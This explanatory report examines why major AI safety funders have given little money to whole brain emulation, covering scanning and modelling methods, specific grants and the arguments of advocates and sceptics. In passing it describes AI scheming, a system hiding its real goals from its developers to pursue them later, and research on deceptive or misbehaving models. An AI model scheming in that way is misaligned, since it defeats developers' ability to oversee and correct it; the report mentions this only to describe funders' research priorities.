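# Why major AI safety funders have mostly declined to fund brain emulation

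## What brain emulation is and how safety funders choose

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one, even for a worm. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, and the idea has since attracted neuroscientists who want a research tool and people who hope to outlive their bodies. It has also attracted people who worry about artificial intelligence and think a copied human mind might be safer than the systems companies now train. Some of them want philanthropists to pay for the research. Safety funders, the philanthropies that give most to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, have put little money into emulation.

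The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that match a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes. A model that matches the outputs in some other way is a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or be able to report that it was missing.

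### Scanning and functionalization

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong that argues against funding brain emulation, divides the work into two steps. Scanning means reading out the state of one brain: which neurons connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions between them), and how strongly. Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. The division is useful, but the memo's numbers are best taken as rough estimates because its author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the calculations.

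Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it up and image it at a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, which is fine enough to make out single synapses. Electron microscopy, which scans very thin slices with electrons, has produced nearly all the existing synapse-level maps. It shows shape well but is poor at showing chemistry, since receptor proteins that work differently can look the same. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times. Light microscopes can then resolve the synapses, and fluorescent antibodies can mark the receptor types. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome, and the field is called connectomics.

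To run a connectome as a simulation, a modeller has to give every neuron a rule for how it behaves. One of the simplest treats the neuron as a leaky container of charge: incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains away steadily, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Even this rule needs values for the leak rate and the threshold, which the wiring alone does not supply. Researchers get them by recording neurons in living animals and adjusting the model until its behaviour matches the recordings. They hold back some recordings to test the result.

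Researchers understand how a neuron responds over milliseconds better than they understand how the brain learns. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days and weeks, through molecular machinery that responds to sleep, hormones and drugs. Most existing brain models leave out these changes and hold the connections fixed. By the memo's estimate, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

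The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard example of having a wiring map without adequate rules for how the neurons behave. Its nervous system has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had the wiring diagram since 1986, yet the best digital worms manage little beyond basic movement. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He is right, but the worm is weaker evidence that the missing information can't be obtained, because nobody has had the data to fit a worm model properly. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm thrashes its head so fast that the best recordings catch fewer than a third of its neurons, and only about half when researchers hold it still.

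Research on fruit flies gives some reason for optimism. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated a fly's brain using its complete wiring and simple rules for when neurons fire. When the group simulated the taste of sugar in the sensory cells, activity spread to the feeding circuits in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from real flies. So a good wiring map and simple rules can reproduce some of the brain's function. But most of the simulated brain was inactive during the test, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

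The opposite failure is to have rules for how neurons behave but no map of their connections. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics chips. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from a team member's MRI scan, which blurs vast numbers of cells together. They also gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It did not hold the scanned man's memories, because the scan did not capture that information.

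### The size of the problem

Wiring maps are complete only for very small animals. The table gives approximate neuron counts and the state of mapping that Zanichelli and colleagues recorded in September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and for a male brain with its nerve cord |
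| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, mostly without human checking |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

A human brain therefore has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Its synapses are harder to count. The LessWrong memo uses 170 trillion, Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion. The size of the scanning job depends on which estimate is right, but all of them are millions of times the 50 million connections in the fly map.

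Nearly all the information that distinguishes one brain from another is probably in its synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits for each synapse, enough to record its location, type and strength, which comes to about two petabytes for a whole brain. Settings for the individual neurons add less than one per cent to that. If this is right, funders would largely pay for functionalization once for the whole field, but scanning would have to be paid for again with each new person.

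### Why people worried about AI took an interest

With AI systems built by machine learning, it is hard to tell what goals a system has, or whether it has any. An emulated person might start with human values, because the copy would include whatever in the brain produces them. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that people might find an emulation easier to understand than other AI because they have long experience of understanding human minds. The profile also warns that human motives may not survive in an alien digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, took up the subject hoping that emulation would help to align AI with human values. He has become less sure of this because AI is moving so fast, and now argues for emulation more on the grounds of its value to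 science and medicine.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of the safety funders. It advises donors and has directed more than $8 billion of their money since 2014, for malaria nets and vitamin A supplements as well as AI. It now does this through 14 funds. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

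Two smaller funders have often backed people and projects too small or too odd for a large foundation. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small committee chooses the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, runs grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders assesses applications. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, is much smaller than Coefficient Giving and much friendlier to emulation. Its *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) brought together researchers in connectomics, brain preservation and AI safety to discuss whether brain technology could make AI safer.

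Philanthropy for AI safety is small compared with other causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy against climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. The present figure is probably higher, since Coefficient Giving expanded its technical safety grants in 2025. Even so, a single project to emulate an insect-sized brain would take a large share of a year's giving, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

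Funders seldom publish their refusals, so their reasons are hard to establish. An official statement is stronger evidence than an essay by a staff member, which may be only that person's opinion. The absence of a grant is weaker evidence still. It does not by itself show that staff considered emulation and judged it a poor use of money, because it might be that nobody applied, or that the donor refused a grant the advisers would have approved. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and that it offers these to other donors. Its example is conservative policy groups, and it does not mention emulation in this context.

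### How they choose

Coefficient Giving says it chooses both causes and individual grants by three criteria: importance (the scale and severity of the problem), neglectedness (whether the problem already receives enough attention and money), and tractability (how likely more resources are to produce real progress). Emulation does well on neglectedness, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. But a field can also be small because the problem is intractable or the answer would come too late to matter, so neglectedness alone is a weak reason to fund emulation.

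A funder then has to consider a grant's counterfactual effect, meaning what the grant changes compared with what would have happened without it. A grant for a microscope changes almost nothing if another donor was about to pay for it, and if the microscope would have arrived a year later anyway, the grant only makes it available a year sooner. A grant can also increase a group's funding by more than its own amount. Many groups that Coefficient Giving supports want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

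Finally, a funder compares the proposal with other uses of the money. The bar is the return on the last grant the funder would otherwise make, and the funder rejects a proposal that falls below it even if the proposal would do some good. Bars differ between donors, so one donor may fund a project that another rejects. For example, Coefficient Giving believes it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, though the multiple warrants some caution because the claim appears in an appeal for new donors.

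To put a number on the comparison, some analysts use basis points per billion (bp/bn). A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The measure counts how many basis points of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent catastrophe, a project removes for each billion dollars spent:

bp/bn = (fall in risk in percentage points × 100) ÷ (cost in billions of dollars)

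Suppose a $50 million programme lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. That is one basis point for $0.05 billion, or 20 bp/bn. A $50 million programme with a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point would have the same score, because the measure uses the expected reduction. If there were an even chance that somebody else would have funded either programme, its expected counterfactual effect would halve and its score would drop to 10. The best opportunities tend to be funded first and later money achieves less, so a score of 20 does not mean that a billion dollars would buy 20 basis points.

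Setting a funding threshold is harder than calculating a project's score. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* tries to derive one from the price of saving a life, using a benchmark of £5,000 from the charity analysts SoGive. Removing one basis point of extinction risk saves the equivalent of 800,000 lives at the low end, roughly 0.01 per cent of the people now alive, and 5 × 10⁵¹ at the high end. The acceptable price per basis point therefore ranges from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10⁵⁵, which is far more than all the money in the world. Even the lower figure would admit any project that scored at least a quarter of a basis point per billion pounds. That threshold is of little use to a funder who has a limited budget and better options, and so has to compare grants. Coefficient Giving's three criteria have no numerical thresholds. Anyone who judges that emulation falls below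 a safety funder's threshold in bp/bn is therefore estimating the threshold as well as the grant's score.

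## What the funders have and have not paid for

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has at least twice funded brain mapping, a technology that emulation would need. Both times, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave about $3 million to Ed Boyden's Synthetic Neurobiology Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It filed both gifts under scientific research rather than AI risk, and its stated reasons were about neuroscience and medicine.

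### The gifts to Boyden's group

In March 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended an unrestricted gift of $2.97 million to Boyden's group to cover two years of salaries, materials and equipment. Boyden had already helped to invent optogenetics, a way of controlling neurons with light. The year before the gift, his group had published expansion microscopy, which at that stage swelled tissue only fourfold. The group hoped to raise at least $20 million over several years to map the brain of a small mammal, possibly the Etruscan shrew, and to record the molecules in its cells as well as the wiring.

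The 2016 gift paid for a first stage of this plan. Chris Somerville, a scientist who had just started advising the funder, thought the technical risks were acceptable but wanted the group to prove its methods before anyone paid for a full map. The group was to work on four problems:

- expanding tissue more than 20 times
- writing software to trace neurons through light-microscope images
- cutting the swollen tissue, which has the consistency of soft jelly, into clean slices
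- giving each neuron its own colour or DNA barcode, so that researchers could tell which fragments belonged together

Staff cared most about the tracing software and getting antibodies into the tissue to mark synapses. They thought the group could make real progress even if it managed only fivefold expansion.

Open Philanthropy explained that its staff considered success realistic, though highly uncertain, and believed it would have a major impact on neuroscience. They thought Boyden was an outstanding scientist and found his published comparisons of mapping methods convincing. Estimates for mapping a mouse brain by electron microscopy ranged from about $200 million to $1 billion, and staff thought Boyden's methods might reduce the cost to tens of millions. They hoped cheaper maps would help research on schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease and narrow the range of theories about how the brain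 works. They did not list copying a person's mind among the benefits.

The staff also expected the gift to pay for much work that would otherwise go unfunded. Boyden's lab had about $5 million a year, but donors had restricted much of it to other purposes, and the staff thought most science funders avoided speculative work and new tools. They hoped the US National Institutes of Health or another established funder would take over if the first results were good. Their view that the gift was needed rested partly on Boyden's account of his dealings with other funders, which outsiders can't check because he asked the staff to keep the details confidential.

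The idea for the gift came from Dario Amodei, who was then a scientific adviser to the funder and now runs the AI company Anthropic. He began looking into Boyden's work in early 2015, and staff approached Boyden on his recommendation. Open Philanthropy called its reliance on this referral its largest concern about the gift. It had not compared the project with others in neuroscience, or neuroscience with other basic sciences, and it conceded that a critic could fault it for following a trusted adviser into his own field. Staff meant Somerville's review as a check, but they had not worked with him long enough to know how far to trust his judgement either. Good Ventures published a shorter account with the same reasons and concern, and neither organisation doubted the quality of Boyden's work.

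Staff also considered whether the gift might make AI more dangerous. Someone had told them that faster brain mapping could leave less time for safety research, or could steer AI towards brain-inspired designs that would be harder to manage. Open Philanthropy said these arguments did not affect its decision. It found them highly speculative and saw plausible arguments that the research would reduce the risk instead, and Amodei expected neuroscience to have little effect on AI. So in 2016 Open Philanthropy neither supported brain mapping as a safety measure nor rejected it as a danger. It is hard to judge how well staff examined the danger, because they chose not to publish the arguments. They also relied partly on the intuition of Amodei, who had recommended the gift.

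In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave the group $3 million over two years to develop expansion microscopy further and use it on the brains of several species, again hoping to make it much cheaper to trace connections in vertebrate brains. Staff had said in 2016 that they would consider further support if the project went well, so the renewal suggests that they were satisfied, but the short announcement does not review the results. Researchers now achieve roughly the expansion that the 2016 gift was meant to achieve. It is unknown how much of that progress would have happened without the money.

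### Money meant to reduce AI risk

Open Philanthropy also made a grant to an expert on emulation, and filed this one under AI risk. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about what society might be like if people could make brain emulations. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) describes a grant of $277,435 over three years for him to study a different future, in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or state controls it. Staff cited the book as evidence that Hanson would do the job well, and found it thoughtful, though they did not accept all of its claims. The grant shows that they knew about emulation and did not consider it a silly subject, but none of the money was for emulation research.

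Nine years later, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set out in detail the technical safety research the funder wanted. It offered about $40 million over five months, usually in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, none of which covers neuroscience, connectomics or emulation. Almost all concern machine learning systems, particularly large language models. For example, researchers could propose ways to get a model to misbehave despite its training, or to detect dangerous behaviour from its internal workings.

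An emulation project might have fitted under "moonshots", the heading for entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. But staff warned that they would set a high bar for this area and encouraged applicants to choose another if they could. They also wanted applicants to explain how each proposal would deal with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers so that it can pursue them later. Anyone proposing emulation would have had to argue that an emulated human was less likely to scheme than a trained model, or would help people control models that schemed.

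Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, that it was not a ranking of the most important research, and that some of the money would go to work outside it. Staff acknowledged that fundamental work can take decades to become useful, but invited some anyway because they thought there might be enough time. Applications within the listed areas still had priority, so an emulation researcher would have been right to think the odds were poor.

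The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants totalling $34.33 million, but no recipient for emulation or connectomics. The closest is a $175,000 grant to the Foresight Institute, about half of one per cent of the total. It was general support, which Foresight could spend on any of its activities. Most of the other grants were also general support, so the list is a better guide to which organisations received money than to how they used it.

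The absence is a little more informative because the fund's recommenders do not have to agree. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. They discuss and revise their estimates, and Jaan Tallinn decides how much weight to give each person. In 2025, AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received $200,000 entirely through a track with three recommenders, while the other tracks recommended nothing for it. An emulation project would therefore have needed only a few enthusiastic recommenders, and either no project found them or nobody submitted one.

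But the 2025 table would not show an emulation grant from an earlier round. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to roughly $111 million for rounds between 2019 and 2024, about three times as much as in 2025.

Public information about the Long-Term Future Fund is less complete. The fund's report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covered 18 grants worth $982,469 and announced that grantees no longer had to accept a public report. Since then, the fund could have paid for emulation work without disclosing it. The report also acknowledged $675,000 from Tallinn, given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the two funds' money is not wholly separate, although different people choose their grants.

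### Foresight's programme

The Foresight Institute has funded emulation research explicitly in the hope of making AI safer. When it launched its programme, it invited proposals to speed up emulation, which might change the order in which technologies arrive. It reasoned that AGI without human values might be less dangerous if software minds with those values existed by the time it arrived. The programme also covered computer security, cryptography and ways for many AI systems to coexist safely.

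Foresight was also interested in "lo-fi" emulation, which tries to capture how a brain functions without reproducing its full structure. A lo-fi model might need much less scanning. But if it matches a person's behaviour through different internal processes, Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation. So some of what Foresight has funded as emulation is not emulation in the strict sense.

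Foresight Institute has funded work on several different parts of the problem. It gave seed money to a project that aims to measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs, which would supply some of the rules that worm models lack. Another grantee proposed to image expanded tissue with X-rays, hoping to make imaging fast enough to map human connectomes. A third was developing silicon nanoparticles that reduce the scattering of light in living brain tissue, so that microscopes can see deeper. One project skips scanning and tries to produce a mature brain in software by simulating its growth from a single cell. Foresight also paid for a report on human-scale emulation, intended to attract researchers and donors to the field.

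The same call funded work that has little to do with emulation, such as training AI models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, in the hope of making the models less deceptive. Foresight's descriptions of these projects do not include amounts, so they do not show how much of the money went to emulation.

The programme is small in any case. In 2026 fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing website, put its total at about $3 million a year. That second-hand figure covers AI safety, secure computing, longevity and nanotechology as well as neurotechnology. If it is right, the two gifts to Boyden's group together equal about two years of Foresight's giving across all these areas. Foresight's current call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, includes emulation and is open until 31 October 2026. Grants are typically between $30,000 and $100,000 but can be larger. About 30 grants at the top of that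 range would match the 2016 gift. Foresight's past grantees include Boyden and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops tools for brain mapping.

Grants of this size can pay for a prototype or a few months of a researcher's time, but not for a connectome of a large brain. Even the gifts to Boyden's group were for developing methods. No safety funder's public grants come close to the cost of an emulation programme, and governments spend far more on brain research than these philanthropies do.

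Foresight's reasons for including emulation have also shifted. At the launch it hoped emulation would change the order in which technologies arrive. A later announcement, *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, justified the neurotechnology grants by their potential to improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances. The current call groups emulation with nanotechnology and biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains for possible revival, as science that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. This seems to present emulation more as a benefit of that transition than as a way to achieve it.

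The selection criteria still reflect the older purpose. Foresight Institute judges applications partly on how far they could reduce existential risk from AI, and it favours projects with concrete results within one to three years. These criteria suit a new imaging method or a better worm model much more than a plan to copy a human brain. Foresight also showed signs of caution in a separate notice, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, where it said it was changing the focus of its neurotechnology grants and would support only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

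### How much a missing grant reveals

Safety funders have given little to emulation, but it is harder to show that they declined to fund it. None appears to have published a rejection of an emulation proposal, and even a known rejection would be hard to interpret. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2024 that one can't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal alone, and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. Staff turn down most proposals they see, sometimes because they think a good project would suit another funder better or because they have other priorities that quarter.

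A critic replied that a refusal used to be a fair sign that most staff did not think the proposal more cost-effective than the grants they recommended. Muehlhauser denied that this was ever true, since staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. The critic answered that, until late 2023, staff had said it would be extraordinary for the organisation to reject a proposal most of them considered much more cost-effective than its average grant. If the critic is right, an older refusal would be reasonable evidence that most staff were unimpressed, but this would count against emulation only if someone found an older refusal of an emulation proposal.

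Perhaps few people applied. Foresight's grantees show that some researchers do seek funding for emulation, at least in small amounts. Applying to Open Philanthropy would have taken little effort, since the 2025 call required only a 300-word expression of interest and Open Philanthropy urged people to send one even if they were unsure. However, Open Philanthropy also used the call to direct researchers to other funders, including Foresight, and emulation researchers may have gone straight there. Without figures on who applied, it is impossible to tell whether Open Philanthropy received few emulation proposals or rejected many.

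A shortage of applications would not entirely explain the lack of grants, because funders can go looking for projects. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff approached Boyden after an adviser had taken an interest in his work. Safety funders could approach emulation researchers in the same way, and the apparent lack of any such effort suggests that emulation has not been a high priority for them.

Individuals connected with the funders have said more. A Coefficient Giving researcher wrote the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which assesses the field but is not a grant decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for its current round is closer to one. The fund has set aside $2–4 million for what it calls human self-enhancement and empowerment, including technologies that could help people keep pace with AI (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The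 announcement does not mention emulation, though an emulation project could plausibly qualify.

One recommender assessing those applications explained their preferences in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026). They favour raising human intelligence through reprogenetics, which would let parents make choices about their future children's genes. They are sceptical of emulation, partly because it is difficult but mainly because they think it is dangerous, and they would have to change their mind about its safety before wanting to support an emulation project. The recommender says these views do not represent the fund. Several other recommenders are assessing the same applications, and the fund expects to announce the results by the end of November 2026.

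## The case that emulation is a neglected bet

Advocates of emulation argue that it could make AI safer in ways that other research can't, and that one funder could make a large difference because so few people work on it. Some of them have since lost confidence in parts of this argument, including David Dalrymple (davidad), who proposed a detailed plan for emulating a human brain.

### How emulation might make AI safer

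Salamon set out much of the case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it. Salamon did not expect a world of emulated people to last. She argued that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulation would soon lead to AGI or to a permanent halt in research. But she thought humanity's chances were probably better if it went through emulation first.

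One reason was that emulation could give researchers more time to work on safety. If a country developed it four years before its rivals, the lead the United States had with the atomic bomb, and could run emulations a thousand times faster than biological brains, its researchers would get four thousand years of working time before anyone caught up. In a close race, they would be tempted to skip the safety work. But the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, which would turn the four years into only twenty.

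Copying has other advantages. An emulated researcher could save a copy when their concentration peaked and restart from it later. A project could test the same copy in many situations before trusting it with anything dangerous. If computers improved, emulated researchers would speed up along with the AI systems they were studying. Salamon acknowledged that people might have moral objections to using emulations in this way, and that a totalitarian government could use the same methods to fix its subjects' goals.

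All this assumes that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI trained in the usual way. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion between Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and an organiser who writes as jacobjacob, gives a reason to think so. An AI that learns to imitate a person, even from recordings of their brain, may match its training data but behave differently from the person in a new situation. A model built from the physical causes of the person's behaviour does not have to extrapolate from examples in this way. That is a good reason to prefer emulation to imitation, but only if the scan captures all the causes that matter.

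Speed may not be enough. Commenters on the discussion suggested that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work might still settle on a solution that seemed plausible but killed everyone, but that emulation would also let researchers improve their minds. In the most ambitious version, engineers would enhance an emulated person step by step until they had a superintelligence that still cared about people. They could test each change on a copy and discard the copy if it went wrong. Salamon saw the possibility but warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender who is sceptical of emulation also wants cleverer humans to work on AI, but prefers reprogenetics.

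Emulations might also be useful as working examples of human values, which researchers could study to help align other AI. This would take only a few emulations rather than a whole workforce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes the idea, although its author doubts that anyone needs such an example. Schons first took up emulation with a similar hope. Dalrymple and Thiergart sought money for a much cheaper experiment along these lines, to test whether data from human brains could help a language model predict text and bring it closer to human preferences.

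Emulated workers might also make a moratorium on other kinds of AGI easier to keep. AGI is tempting largely because it could do the work of many people cheaply. If emulations already did that work, companies and governments would gain less by breaking the ban. They would also have a new reason to police large computers, since a criminal could enslave a stolen copy of a person on a private server.

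The difficulty is cost. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more in total than AGI. An effective moratorium would relax this condition, because emulations would then have to compete only with human workers and weaker AI. But emulations could help establish a moratorium only if they arrived before AGI, or before the collapse of the ban meant to allow time to develop them.

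*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that the risk from finished emulations would probably be worth taking, given the danger that AGI already poses. It objects to what AI developers could do with the partial understanding of the brain that researchers would gain along the way.

### Dalrymple's plan

Dalrymple presented his plan at the 2023 workshop, in a talk about how to pursue emulation if AGI might be only ten years away. He described it as the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* puts it at about $500 billion over 15 years. It would work roughly as follows:

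1. Grow organoids, which are small clumps of human brain cells, thin enough to see through. Record the activity of their neurons while they are alive.
2. Slice and expand the same organoids, label their receptors and other important proteins with fluorescent markers, and image them.
3. Train an AI model to predict the recorded activity from the images.
4. Test the method on slices of human brain.
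5. Slice and expand a whole human brain, and divide the pieces among a vast number of automated microscopes.
6. Use the AI model to fill in the rules for each neuron, and run the result on computers.

The plan includes organoids because nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain. Dalrymple hoped that an AI model could learn from small samples how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply what it learned to a brain that researchers had scanned but not recorded.

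The imaging alone would require a huge industrial effort. A human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. If the tissue expands 11 times in each direction, its volume grows more than 1,300 times, to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer of tissue at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second. Dalrymple's estimate for a ten-year scan was therefore:

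microscope time = 1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds

number of microscopes = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years ≈ 600,000

cost = 600,000 × $200,000 ≈ $120 billion

This leaves out research and the cost of running the project. Another participant noted that mass production could make the microscopes far cheaper. If the price fell by 20 per cent each time total output doubled, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first. The real saving would probably be smaller, because manufacturers have already made many light-sheet microscopes, so total output would double fewer times.

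Dalrymple also worked out a much cheaper option. A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, can image tissue far faster than a light-sheet microscope. If researchers made the present technique ten times faster, 300 synchrotron beamlines could scan the expanded brain in ten years for about $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few chemical labels, so this option would work only if a neuron's shape and the size of its synapses were enough to predict which proteins it contained. To find out, researchers would first have to label and count the proteins in samples from every area of the brain.

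Dalrymple expected membrane proteins to be the main obstacle. He put the chance that they would prevent emulation at about 70 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Thought is fast, and chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals much further than across a synapse. He inferred that thought depends on synapses and the electrical activity of cell membranes, so an emulation could leave out much of the brain's other chemistry. But membranes contain many kinds of protein that affect how a neuron responds, and he guessed that dozens of them matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a microscope can read only four to six protein labels in one pass. Researchers could wash the labels out and add new ones, but repeated washing might damage the tissue. They could also join several dyes into one multicoloured label,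 though Dalrymple was unsure whether the chemistry would work.

Other speakers at the workshop thought this picture of the brain was too simple. According to Foresight Institute, Barry Bentley reported that a synapse connects only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons in *C. elegans* whose activity is correlated. He took this as evidence that neurons also communicate in other ways, which a map of synapses would miss. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both of them. But Bentley also noted that most of the worm's receptors for chemical signals are on cells with no synapse from the cells that release those signals.

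Another participant was more worried about how the research would proceed. When a simulation disagreed with an experiment, the team would have to work out whether the fault lay in the simulation, the scan, the recording or a biological process they had overlooked. A model with enough adjustable settings might fit the data and still be wrong. Dalrymple replied that organoids are small enough for researchers to repeat the whole cycle quickly. But organoids have no behavior, so the only test is whether the simulated activity looks right. With a worm, researchers could train the animal to look for food in a certain place and see whether the emulation remembered the location.

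If he had $1 billion, Dalrymple would begin by recruiting separate teams to work on the protein labels, building a synchrotron beamline for imaging brains, growing more varied organoids and designing robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He would also finish emulating *C. elegans*. One commenter in the discussion wanted to emulate the worm before anything larger, to check that scans capture what determines behaviour. That seems sensible, since a failure with a worm would cost far less than a failure with a human brain.

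The most serious problem is that the finished emulation might be unable to learn or form memories. Dalrymple said this would probably be true of an emulation made by any process he knew of. Commenters argued over whether it would still be useful. An emulated maths prodigy might do well in an exam using what they had learned before the scan, but an emulated physicist who could not build on new ideas would be unlikely to produce original research.

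Dalrymple thought such emulations might be enough if people could divide hard problems into pieces small enough to solve without learning anything new, but he was very unsure whether they could. He also thought that even emulations with a full ability to learn would not save the world, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing the idea. So a funder who wanted to back his plan would have to find someone else to lead it.

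### Why a small field might be attractive

Dalrymple's budget is roughly a thousand times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. No safety funder could pay for it, so the practical case for funding emulation depends on much smaller grants.

The case starts with how few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on it, and think the total would probably still be under 5,000 if it included everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They argue that in a field this small, one person joining or leaving can change its direction. A short summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 applies the same reasoning to money, claiming that any funder who enters the field can have an outsized effect.

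In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons argues that the field has progressed slowly partly because nobody has organised the work properly. Thousands of scientists worked on the Human Genome Project, whereas OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to simulate *C. elegans*, lists about 125 contributors after a decade. Its modellers relied on data from other laboratories and had no say in what those laboratories measured next. Schons wants a central institute that would record, scan and model the same brains. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that a well-funded team would succeed.

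Schons thinks useful work could start with less than $5 million over two to five years. The money would pay for reliable public data on the field and for efforts to attract researchers and donors. A grant of that size would have been within the usual range of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research. His list extends to a faithful emulation of an insect-sized brain, which he thinks would take three to eight years and about $100 million. Many of the projects he suggests have only a few people working on them, or none.

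The field is less neglected if one counts the research it depends on. *Press & Media*, the report's page for journalists, puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. Schons puts it at $8 billion over ten years, or about $0.8 billion a year. Emulation researchers can use much of what this money produces, such as better microscopes, even if safety funders contribute nothing.

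Neglectedness is also a better guide to a grant's effect on the field than to its effect on AI risk. A few million dollars might double the number of people working on some part of emulation and still make no difference to safety, if emulation came too late or turned out not to help. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote a technical report and did not set out to assess whether funding emulation would reduce AI risk.

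### The portfolio argument

The portfolio argument is that safety funders should back emulation even if it will probably fail, because it might succeed where their other grants do not. Most of their technical grants go towards making machine learning systems safe. Emulation will add little if that work succeeds, but a small investment in a different approach could be worth a great deal if it fails. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, made a related case to the 2023 workshop. Foresight Institute reports that he urged people in AI alignment to explore neglected approaches, and asked whether alignment was short of money or could usefully absorb much larger sums.

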